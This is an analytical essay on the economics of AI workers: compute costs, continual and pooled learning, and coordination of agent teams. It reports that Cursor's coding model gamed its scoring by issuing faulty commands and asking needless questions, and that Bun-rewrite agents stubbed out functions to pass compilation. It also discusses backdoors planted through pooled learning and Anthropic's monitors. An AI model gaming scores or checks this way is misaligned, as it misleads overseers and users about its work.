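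The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report of September 2026 listed in *Economic impact of AI*, tracked five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score has dropped by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost 77 cents next year and 6 cents the year after. Epoch AI earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. That wide range is a reason for caution about any single rate, particularly for office work that is unlike a mathematics problem.

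Customers who want the best model benefit much less from falling prices. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Epoch AI's Ben Cottier explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks the longer they think, so people have a reason to spend more on each task even as any given result becomes cheaper. Prices per token show both trends. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025. By May 2026, Kimi K2.6 matched it fairly closely on Epoch AI's index of capabilities for $4, but GPT-5.5, a newer and better model, cost about $30.

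Long sessions raise the cost of running AI workers. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce 40 times fewer tokens when each request includes 128,000 tokens of text instead of 8,000. It also cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, or $75,000 over a year of 250 working days.

The revenue estimate by Li and Bye also implies a price for frontier agents. If a fifth of the computing power served customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. That fifth would run 7 to 34 million of the 33 to 171 million agents, so each would bring in between $76,000 and $800,000 a year, or about $9 to $92 for every hour it ran. An hour of a frontier agent's time is therefore not obviously cheaper than an hour of a person's, and the agent's advantage comes from how much it finishes in that hour.

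### What happens when everyone wants one

Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI projects that supply will grow 3.4-fold a year. If this continues, Epoch expects tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. Li and Bye see a risk that demand will instead fall short of supply, creating a glut of agents and pushing prices down. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, far less than the trillions their hardware could earn at current prices.

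These forecasts can be reconciled. If customers use ten times as many tokens but pay only five times as much in total, the average price per token has halved, probably because much of the growth is in cheap models. The most capable models can still be scarce.

An AI worker that could replace an employee would change demand much more abruptly. A firm that pays an analyst $100,000 a year would pay almost that much for an AI worker that did the same job, and so would its competitors. With too few chips for all of them, the rent of a chip would rise towards the value of the work it could do. This is the reasoning behind Patel's figure of $250,000 a year for a chip that can run an AI software engineer. AI workers would go first to the best-paid work they could do. Other employers would keep their staff until more chips arrived and the rent fell below the wages they were paying.

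The philosopher Toby Ord argues that newer training methods mainly make models more expensive to run and so create a lasting economic burden. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain calls this framing useful but replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. High running costs would then delay the replacement of labour without preventing it, and if that cost falls 13-fold a year, the delay could be short.

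### Sudden in one occupation, staged across the economy

The hardware expected by the end of 2027 could not run enough frontier agents to replace most of the world's workers. If a fifth of it served customers, it would supply as many working hours as 28 to 144 million people, or about 1 to 4 per cent of the world's workforce, before adjusting for the agents' speed or mistakes. But there are only about 30 million software engineers worldwide, so the supply of chips would allow a very sudden change in one large occupation, or several small ones, but would limit how many AI could take over at once.

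Staged replacement could still be fast. If supply kept growing 3.4-fold a year, that fifth of the chips would match the whole world's working hours between 2030 and the end of 2031. Growth at this rate would probably need far more investment than today's $1 trillion a year, so this could easily happen several years later.

The conclusion changes if the first model able to do most office jobs is cheap to run, or soon becomes cheap. One fifth of 1.9 billion efficient agents would supply the hours of 1.6 billion people, nearly half the world's workforce, using chips already in place. Developers could load the new weights in far less time than it takes to build a data centre. To run 48 agents per chip instead of between one and four, each agent would have to become 11 to 58 times cheaper to run. That would take about 11 to 19 months if costs fell 13-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's benchmarks. Part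 of that decline comes from better chips, which a company can't add to the hardware it already owns, so the wait would be longer.

The number of agents per chip is therefore more informative than the number of chips, provided that researchers measure it on the first models that can do whole jobs reliably. They would also need to know how fast the cost of a month of accounting or legal work falls, including failed attempts and human checking. If that cost fell only threefold a year, a 58-fold cut would take almost four years, and a shortage of chips would slow the change for at least that long. If it fell 13-fold a year, the shortage would delay the change by little more than a year and a half.

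## Whether copies can pool what they learn at work

Even with enough chips for a million AI workers, the "hive mind" that Beren Millidge described would need a way to pass what one copy learns at work to the rest. Developers have four methods. They can average weight changes during training, occasionally retrain a model on records of its use, merge separately trained models, or let every copy read and write the same notes. All four work to some extent today, but they pass on different things.

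| Method | What the copies share | How fast | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weight changes | Changes to every weight | Seconds | Whatever only one copy came across | Fast links, and copies that stay identical |
| Retraining on records | Sessions of work and people's reactions | Hours to months | Lessons the reactions don't show, and some old skills | Training and retesting |
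| Merging models | Finished sets of weights | Weeks | Skills that clash | A bigger model, or a worse one |
| Shared notes | Text | Minutes | Anything nobody can put into words | Reading the notes again in every session |

### Averaging needs an answer key

Hinton's digital copies exchange a trillion bits at a time by averaging. The amount of data is not a serious obstacle for AI workers, since most copies of a large model run in data centres with fast connections. If a model has a trillion weights and each change takes two bytes, a full set of changes is two terabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 40 seconds.

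Copies doing office work also have to start each round with identical weights. If two copies learn separately for months, they may store the same skill in different connections, and averaging their weights could then damage both versions. Each copy also needs feedback on how its answers should have been different. In training, an example usually comes with a correct answer or a program that scores the attempt. When an AI worker writes a letter to an insurer's customer, it may be weeks before anyone knows whether the letter was any good, and often nobody records the result.

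### New weights every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, gets around this by using its customers' reactions as the score. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, it described a system that can release an improved model as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that each cycle begins with billions of tokens from programmers' sessions with Composer, Cursor's coding model. The company turns the programmers' reactions into scores, works out how to adjust all the weights, tests the new version and then releases it. When one programmer deletes a bad piece of code, that can therefore slightly improve the code other programmers get the next day.

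Cursor already pools learning this way in a working product, but the gains it reports are small. In a comparison between versions, the improved model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Users' reactions are a noisy guide to quality, so the company needs large batches of them to improve the model. An unusual lesson from one office will hardly change the model's weights until the same lesson comes from many others.

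Programming also suits the method better than most work does. Composer's users usually react within an hour of seeing an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

### How new lessons erase old ones

Training a model on new tasks can make it worse at old ones, a problem known as "catastrophic forgetting" (Behrouz and Mirrokni, *Introducing Nested Learning*, 2025). Researchers have known about it since 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

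Training a model to answer a new question can make it get an old one wrong. Suppose a model has only two weights, both at 5, and answers an old question correctly whenever they add up to 10. A new question requires the first weight to be 8. Training on the new question alone moves the first weight to 8 and leaves the second at 5, so they add up to 13 and the old answer is now wrong. Weights of 8 and 2 would have worked for both questions, but nothing in the new training pushed the second weight down. The same problem arises in a large model, which has billions of weights that each help with many skills.

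Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, though this requires more training. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares an add-on to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can improve a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Baseten (2026), an AI infrastructure company, argues that no known method avoids the trade-off between learning new skills and keeping old ones, and that this pushes companies towards narrow, specialised models.

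Merging is meant to keep the specialists separate inside one model. In a "mixture of experts", the network has many separate parts and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. According to Easygoing Nerd's blog post *How Modern LLMs Learn New Skills Without Forgetting Old Ones*, the Allen Institute for AI trained experts in legal reasoning, scientific papers and translation separately, then combined them without measurable loss of older skills. The blog is thin evidence, and the experts covered whole subjects that the developers had chosen. Combining what copies learn in ten thousand workplaces would mean reconciling lessons that overlap and sometimes contradict each other. Patel expects developers to manage this but offers no method.

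### Continual learning in late 2026

Most generative AI systems in use still had fixed weights in February, according to S&P Global (2026), but researchers are trying to change that. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a system that collects a model's attempts at real tasks and trains the model on them in the background while customers keep using it. The system learns from a single attempt at each task, because real customers don't repeat a request many times so that the model can practice.

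*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes giving models regular periods offline. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model keeps new information in a small, fast-changing memory while it is in use. During "sleep" it copies that information into previously unused parts of the network, to avoid overwriting old knowledge, and then clears the fast memory. It also generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, and trains on the most useful ones. In one test the model learned to translate into several unfamiliar languages in turn with almost no loss in the earlier ones, while a model retrained in the ordinary way forgot them.

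Search Engine Journal describes tests of how well one model keeps what it has taken in. These tests don't show that separate copies can combine what they have learned. The researchers ran their mathematics test on a model with 8 billion weights, a small fraction of what the largest models have. When Google published an earlier design by some of the same researchers, Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

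There is now some early evidence that editing particular weights can insert a particular lesson, as Patel once imagined. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a blog post in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. In a preprint from November, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights. Its best edit raised its score from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, but every session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. No one appears to have replicated the result.

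Practice may be ahead of research here. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, says it shows developers retraining on new data every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. He calls this "janky" in a reply that Zvi quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. The scenario places it in early 2027. In March 2026, Cursor was already updating a model several times a day, though only for programming.

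### An experiment with shared notes

Keeping notes avoids overwriting weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested notes on 97 simulated requests from bank customers. The AI agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents, and it succeeded only if it left the customer's records exactly as they should be. Each agent went through all the requests four times, talking to a simulated customer whose behavior varied.

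After each conversation, the agent could add a short rule to a shared store, in the form "when this happens, do that", but its weights never changed. In one version it found out only whether it had succeeded, and in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

| Success rate | No notes | Notes after a right-or-wrong verdict | Notes after corrections | The other model's notes |
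|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The last column, which is the most relevant to pooling, shows that each model did better with notes the other had written. Sonnet improved even though Mistral was much weaker. Written lessons can therefore pass between systems with completely different weights, which isn't possible by averaging weights.

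The experiment is much less encouraging about learning a job in general. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other requests, but agents succeeded on first attempts about as often as they did without notes. Nearly all the improvement came when an agent met the same request again. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each request depended on its own rule. Their agents also received perfectly accurate feedback, which real companies can't provide. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Still, a call centre whose customers bring the same few hundred problems could benefit a great deal.

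*Continual Learning Exam* is a more demanding test for agents. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. In one, an engineer lists the bug fixes that a chip design is missing, then uses that list to investigate a faulty counter and write a patch. Agents have to pass each assignment to reach the next. They can keep notes and reusable procedures throughout, but their weights stay fixed.

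The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments when it could revise each failed one once. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. It passed 86 per cent of the first assignments, and 66, 69, 85 and 70 per cent of the second to fifth assignments it reached. The low completion rate therefore comes mostly from having to pass five assignments in a row. The figures can't show how much the agent learned during a task, because the tasks it was still working on by the fourth assignment were probably those that suited it.

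The software that manages an agent's notes and tools made a large difference. The same six models passed 28 per cent of the assignments on average with Hermes-Agent and 17 per cent with OpenClaw. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes measuring how much of an agent's success comes from accumulated experience by running the agent again with its notes wiped before every task.

### What notes can carry

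Patel imagines saxophone students who each get one session and everyone else's notes, and he argues that none of them would play well. He concludes that AI workers won't do whole jobs as well as people if text files are their only way to carry what they learn from one session to the next.

Zvi was not convinced when Patel first used the saxophone example in 2025. He replied that a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, look up millions more, write its own tools, and give parts of the job to other copies. Its operator can also send in the same "student", in exactly the same state, as often as they like. Zvi is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. A shared knowledge base can therefore hold working programs as well as advice, and a copy can run a program without having mastered the skill itself.

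*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that large contexts and good record-keeping might do the job of human memory without imitating it, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But it adds that a model that learns from its context is probably recombining concepts it already has, whereas changes to its weights could create new ones.

Patel's example is harsher than most office work because his students are complete beginners. A trained model is more like a professional musician who can't remember last night's rehearsal and needs only a note saying that the conductor takes the second page slowly. Notes should work well when the model already has the general skill and lacks only local facts, as in much bookkeeping. They will probably work badly when even experts can't explain what they are doing. For example, the biologist in Patel's earlier story, who could tell a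 macrophage from a dot that looked like one, may never have been able to write down how.

Notes also add work to every session, because each copy has to find and process the right ones. Summarising the notes saves space but loses detail. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system lost 60 per cent of its facts when it compressed its own context.

### When more copies add little

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, points out that running many copies in parallel helps little if each one learns little from an experience. Cursor uses billions of tokens per cycle, which suggests that this is a problem for today's methods. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, agrees that AI systems learn less than people from each experience and are worse at judging their own work. But he considers these differences of degree and says that AI systems are improving on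 both.

Having many copies can make up for slow learning only if many of them meet the same problem. Suppose a model needs a thousand examples to learn something. Ten thousand copies could collect that many examples of a new national tax form in an afternoon, but only the copies inside a particular laboratory could help learn how it stains its slides. Huszár's objection is therefore strongest for local knowledge, the kind Patel thinks AI workers most lack.

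Patel expects diminishing returns even when the copies learn well. The rate depends on how a job's unusual problems are distributed. If 100 kinds of problem each turn up once in 1,000 cases, together they make up 10 per cent of the work. If another 100 kinds each turn up once in 10,000 cases, they make up 1 per cent. After learning the first group, a model needs about ten times as many copies to learn the second equally fast, and gains only a tenth as much.

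In some jobs, however, rare problems come in many more varieties. If there are 1,000 kinds that each turn up once in 10,000 cases, they also make up 10 per cent of the work, and the second tenfold increase in copies helps as much as the first. Diagnosing faults in old industrial equipment is probably closer to this pattern, and routine payroll to the previous one. In both kinds of job, a large pool of copies has an extra advantage when the work changes. A million AI accountants would encounter most of the consequences of a new tax law within days, even if they had stopped learning much from the old one.

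*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, argues that as robots gather more experience, the main difficulty shifts from collecting data to identifying which experiences are worth learning from.

### Secrets and bad lessons

Clients are often least willing to share the sessions that would teach a common model the most. A law firm can't let its strategy for one client improve the AI worker drafting the other side's arguments. Removing names would not be enough, because the strategy itself may be secret. Patel also expects companies to resist sharing for commercial reasons, since switching to a rival developer's AI worker would be expensive once the current one has learned their business.

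Some companies are choosing to keep what their AI workers learn to themselves. Trajectory, a start-up that recently raised $45 million, retrains openly available models on each client's feedback, according to Inc. Russia. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to teach models about contracts and company valuations. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business lets companies build private versions of its models. A bank with 50,000 AI workers could still pool a great deal internally, but a firm with five would have little to pool.

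Mistakes spread through a shared model as easily as skills do. Cursor at first discarded any training session in which Composer issued a faulty command, so those sessions never counted against it. Composer then learned to issue faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking users unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Cursor noticed the fall in edits and changed the scoring. In a slower-moving field such as insurance, a similar fault might reach thousands of offices before anyone noticed the pattern.

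People may also corrupt the model on purpose. Patel asks how a developer that combines lessons from many users could stop one of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes the model misbehave later. Developers can test each new set of weights before releasing it, as Cursor does, but tests catch only the problems someone thought to look for. An administrator can find and delete a bad note, but nobody can yet reliably find and remove a bad lesson spread over billions of weights.

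### The price of a private model

Keeping a separate set of weights for each customer solves much of the confidentiality problem, but it wastes computing power. To produce a token, chips have to read the model's weights from memory. When thousands of sessions use the same weights, one reading serves them all. Patel estimates that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous sessions to use its chips fully. One person running a private version might use a hundred times as much computing power for the same work.

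A large company can keep that many sessions busy, but a dentist's surgery can't. Small add-ons such as LoRA adapters would let many customers share the main weights, but these add-ons can hold only limited changes. Small firms therefore have a financial reason to use a common model, though the need to protect their clients' secrets is a reason not to. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that weight-based learning will first be used for updates that developers compute offline and share among many users, which would favour pooling and the developers with the most customers.

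### A test of pooled learning

Showing that pooling speeds up labour substitution would take more than higher scores on repeated tasks. A better test would put AI workers into, say, 60 similar insurance offices and randomly assign the offices to three groups. The AI workers would keep nothing from week to week in the first group, learn only from their own office in the second, and learn from every office in the group in the third. All would use the same original model throughout, because an upgrade halfway through would hide the effect.

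The researchers would count the hours of human work per 100 finished claims, including checking and correcting, and would later add new offices to each group. Suppose an office that joins in January needs 20 hours per 100 claims in its first week. If an office that joins the pooled group in June needs only 8, while new offices in the other groups still need 20, the AI workers have learned something that carries over to workplaces they have never seen. If the June office also needs 20, the pool has mostly stored answers to problems its members have already met, as in the banking experiment.

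Repeating the study with 6 offices and then with 600 would show how fast the returns to extra copies fall. The researchers would also need to track staffing, because offices that need fewer hours per claim might use the time to settle disputes they used to ignore. Pooled learning would speed up labour substitution only if the offices using it also employed fewer people than the offices without it.

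## Whether large groups of AI agents coordinate well

A thousand AI workers can prepare a thousand tax returns without communicating. On work like this, output grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, so an employer could replace a whole floor of clerks. Coordination matters when many copies work on one job, such as designing a drug or running a company. Dwarkesh Patel's automated firm depends on it, and so does the hope that AI workers will greatly speed up research.

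Even copies that cooperate perfectly lose time if some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a share s of a project has to go one step at a time, and n copies divide the rest equally. They finish faster than a single copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that must go in order | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
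| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

Under Amdahl's law, if 5 per cent of the work has to be done in sequence, a million copies would finish barely faster than a thousand. Even that is optimistic, because the formula leaves out the effort of dividing the work, explaining it and combining the results.

### Coordinators, peers and task boards

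Developers often make one agent the coordinator. It splits a job into parts, assigns them to helper agents and combines the results. Agents can also work as peers, exchanging messages until they agree, or share a task board, a list from which each agent takes the next item.

All of these become harder as the group grows. If a thousand helpers each send a 500-word report, the coordinator has half a million words to read. A group of n peers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk, which is 28 pairs for 8 agents and 499,500 for a thousand. Layers of coordinators reduce how much each one has to read. With one coordinator for every ten agents below it, a thousand workers need 111 coordinators, and a worker's discovery passes through three written summaries before it reaches the top. If each summary keeps 90 per cent of the important details, about 73 per cent reach the top. A task board avoids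 most of this communication, but only if somebody has already divided the job into items that don't affect one another.

Patel predicts almost no miscommunication between copies of one model. But even copies with identical weights know different things once they have read different documents, and today they share what they have read mostly in text. A single agent has everything it has done in one record, while agents in a team have to condense what they know into messages, which loses information. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this loss a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

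### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) is the best-known catalogue of failures. It covers 1,642 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and sorts the failures into 14 types. Some come from the system's design, for example when an agent's role is vague. Others arise between agents, when one misunderstands another or withholds something it needs. The rest are in checking, when nobody tests the result or an agent approves a wrong one. An unchecked error can then spread, because each agent's output is the next one's input.

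An earlier version of the research used five frameworks and 150 tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the researchers tried clearer roles and better coordination, and that these were not enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models won't be enough either, since organisations of capable people can also fail badly if the structure is wrong. A catalogue of failures can't establish that conclusion. Better models should at least ignore fewer instructions, and the catalogue doesn't show whether one agent would have done better for the same money.

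*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents coordinated badly when estimating probabilities. In one group, the agents criticised each other's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in a chain, and the last ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both failures are familiar from human committees. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise finds that groups of agents often fail as human teams do, though perhaps more frequently.

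Most of these failures come from incompetence, but the same analysis also covers agents that skilfully pursue their own goals in ways that harm the group. Even identical copies could do this if a firm told one to cut costs and another to keep customers happy. Patel expects copying to end conflicts of interest inside the firm, but that depends on the copies' instructions as well as their weights.

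### Which tasks gain from a team

Researchers need to compare teams of agents with a single agent that has the same resources to find out whether teams are worth having. Kim and colleagues did this for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in teams of up to four agents. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and limit on total rounds of work. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers together. In the others, agents worked under a coordinator, talked to each other as peers, or did both.

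| Type of work | Success rate of one agent | Change with separate agents | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Adding a coordinator raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35 per cent with one agent to 63 per cent. Teams of peers did best on web research and office tasks, with relative gains of 9 and 6 per cent over one agent. Across all the tasks and team structures, the average effect of using a team was almost zero.

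The difference between finance and Minecraft comes from how the work divides. Several agents can analyse a company at the same time, with one reading news and regulations, another reading the company's official filings and a third studying its operations. A single agent has to do these in turn and tends to run out of rounds before it has covered them properly. To build a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. The teams split these three steps between agents, giving one the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, and spent most of their effort on discussion. Kim and colleagues rated the two kinds of work as almost equally complex, which suggests that the order of the steps mattered more than their difficulty.

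Teams were also expensive. To match a single agent's performance, they used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens.

Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, adding agents usually made results worse, because there was less room for improvement and the overhead of coordinating remained. As models improve, more jobs may therefore need only one agent. If anything, this would speed up the replacement of human workers, since employers could run more AI workers on the same chips.

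The paper estimates that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents but only 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked the work. These figures measure extra computing caused by failed coordination, not wrong answers. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. After the researchers controlled for other differences between the teams, the growth of errors no longer had a statistically significant effect on success.

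Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Each model attempted only 20 software repairs, so the 3 per cent loss with a coordinator comes to two or three repairs out of 160. The researchers' formula picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing, but it explained little more than a third of the variation in success rates. The main limitation is that results from a team of four may not apply to a group of a thousand.

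### Beyond four agents

When *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) surveyed the field, hardly anyone had tried large groups of agents, and the survey predicted that coordination would become harder as groups grew. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens each agent uses when a group builds an application. As agents were added, tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight agents, then rose. Total tokens rose throughout.

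Eight agents is unlikely to be a universal limit, because the figure comes from one way of organising the work on one kind of task. Tokens also measure cost rather than the quality of what the group builds. A company might pay for 50 agents to finish sooner. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes comparing what one extra agent adds with what it costs, including upkeep, much as economists explain why firms stop growing.

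### Sixty-four agents and one program

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes running up to 64 agents at once over 11 days, with about 50 scripted loops assigning their work. The agents translated 535,496 lines of code, and the tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Nobody has tested that estimate, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and developed the model he used.

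About two minutes after Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448 files, they were undoing each other's changes. One agent put unfinished work aside, another brought it back, and then one ran a command that discards unsaved changes. They all ran the same model, but none could tell what the others were working on. Sumner banned these commands and divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. With human staff, he would have had to explain the new rule to 64 people, and some would have forgotten it.

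When the first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the workflow saved them to files and assigned them to agents as tasks. In each group of four agents, one wrote a correction, two only looked for faults in it, and the fourth applied their comments. Some agents misread the instruction to make the code compile and replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, so Sumner had to change the instructions again.

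Sumner's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much each copy contributed. Sixty-four agents running nonstop for 11 days would work about 16,900 hours, and three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year. On Sumner's estimate, each agent-hour therefore replaced at least 20 minutes of an engineer's time, and somewhat more if fewer than 64 agents were often running. That is well under an hour, even though the agents write far faster than people. But the agents finished about 33 times faster than the engineers would have, which mattered more to Sumner because he was not willing to stop work on new features for a year.

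Few projects divide into separate tasks as neatly as this one. The old program defined what each part of the new one should do, most files could go to separate agents, and a test suite with over a million checks showed whether the result worked. The hardest errors involved several components that depended on each other in a circle, so they could not be divided among agents and needed their own workflows. A team designing a new product would have no old version to copy and no finished tests.

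The project also relied on Sumner, who spent three hours agreeing rules for the translation with the model before it began and watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. People later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the new version since June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the new version's number inside his own copy of the tool.

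### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Anthropic runs agents on a much larger scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to a September company statement reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure doesn't show how many worked together. If most were handling separate requests from different employees, they would have needed little more coordination than the thousand tax returns. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents under test had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, so large groups can at least communicate.

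Anthropic's figures are more informative about checking agents. Software examines every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system picks out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Both systems screen for dangerous behaviour, not bad work. Anthropic still relied on people to check the quality of its code in June, when The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the bottleneck.

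In November METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration is probably due to AI, as Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Tens of thousands of agents have coincided with a doubling of speed, which is what Amdahl's law gives when half of the work must be done in sequence. But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a shortage would hold back any number of agents, however well they cooperated. Outsiders can't separate these causes because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report, though METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

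### Why copies make the same mistakes

A group of people can catch errors partly because its members learned different things. Copies of one model had the same training, so they share any factual errors they learned from it. Chance affects how a model words its answers, so asking several copies can expose a one-off mistake, but not one that every copy makes.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for groups of agents, found that each underlying model failed in a characteristic way. Many failed runs finished without an error message, and the AI models used to judge them gave conflicting explanations of what had gone wrong.

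This weakens a popular remedy, which is to give the same task to several agents and accept the answer they agree on. *The Six Sigma Agent* bases its case for reliability on this kind of redundancy. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors. If three reviewers miss errors independently, only 0.1 per cent of errors get past all of them. But if half of the errors each reviewer misses are invisible to every copy of the model, at least 5 per cent get through no matter how many copies review the work.

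| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers fail independently | Errors missed if copies share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

In the second case, even a thousand reviewers would miss 5 per cent. The real size of the shared blind spot will vary by model and kind of work, and a firm can't find it by adding more copies.

The Bun translation suggests that copies of a model can still review each other's work usefully. Sumner's reviewers ran the same model as the agents that wrote the code, but they saw only the finished change and were told to assume it was wrong, and they caught many serious bugs. Most of the 19 faults found later came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The writing and reviewing agents may have shared a blind spot, although human reviewers might well have missed the same faults.

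Firms can reduce the problem by having one developer's model check another's. How much this helps is uncertain, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

The reliance of many organisations on one system is called algorithmic monoculture. Suppose 1,000 accounting firms each have a 1 per cent chance every year of misreading a tax rule. If they use different staff and methods, about ten get it wrong in a typical year. If they all use the same model, none gets it wrong in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 get it wrong in the remaining year. The average number of mistakes is the same, but an insurer that can pay ten claims a year may go bankrupt when a thousand arrive at once. An auditor who uses the same model may also approve the incorrect accounts. Similarly, if every bank uses the same model, a borrower whom it wrongly rates as a bad risk is refused by all of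 them.

A developer that finds such a fault can correct it for everyone within days. Until it is corrected, a firm that has kept some experienced accountants can keep working, while one that has replaced them all has to wait.

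## Whether one system or many makes a difference

Firms that rent the same model can share its mistakes even though no one manages them together. In the automated firm that Dwarkesh Patel imagines, one central AI would also decide what every copy does. Whether such central control could work depends partly on how much a single planner can know, a question economists were already debating in the 1930s.

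### Hayek's knowledge problem

Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner claimed that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have that information. A committee of experts might collect scientific knowledge, but businesses also depend on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, can make a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty.

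This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and much of it disappears when somebody turns it into statistics. Clerks reporting a country's stocks to a central board have to add together goods that differ in location and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek therefore wanted the decision made by the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without hearing about the mine.

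Hayek was writing about people, who can't copy what they know into a central office. Even if they could, the people in that office couldn't read it all. AI might remove both limits.

### When the centre can learn what its branches know

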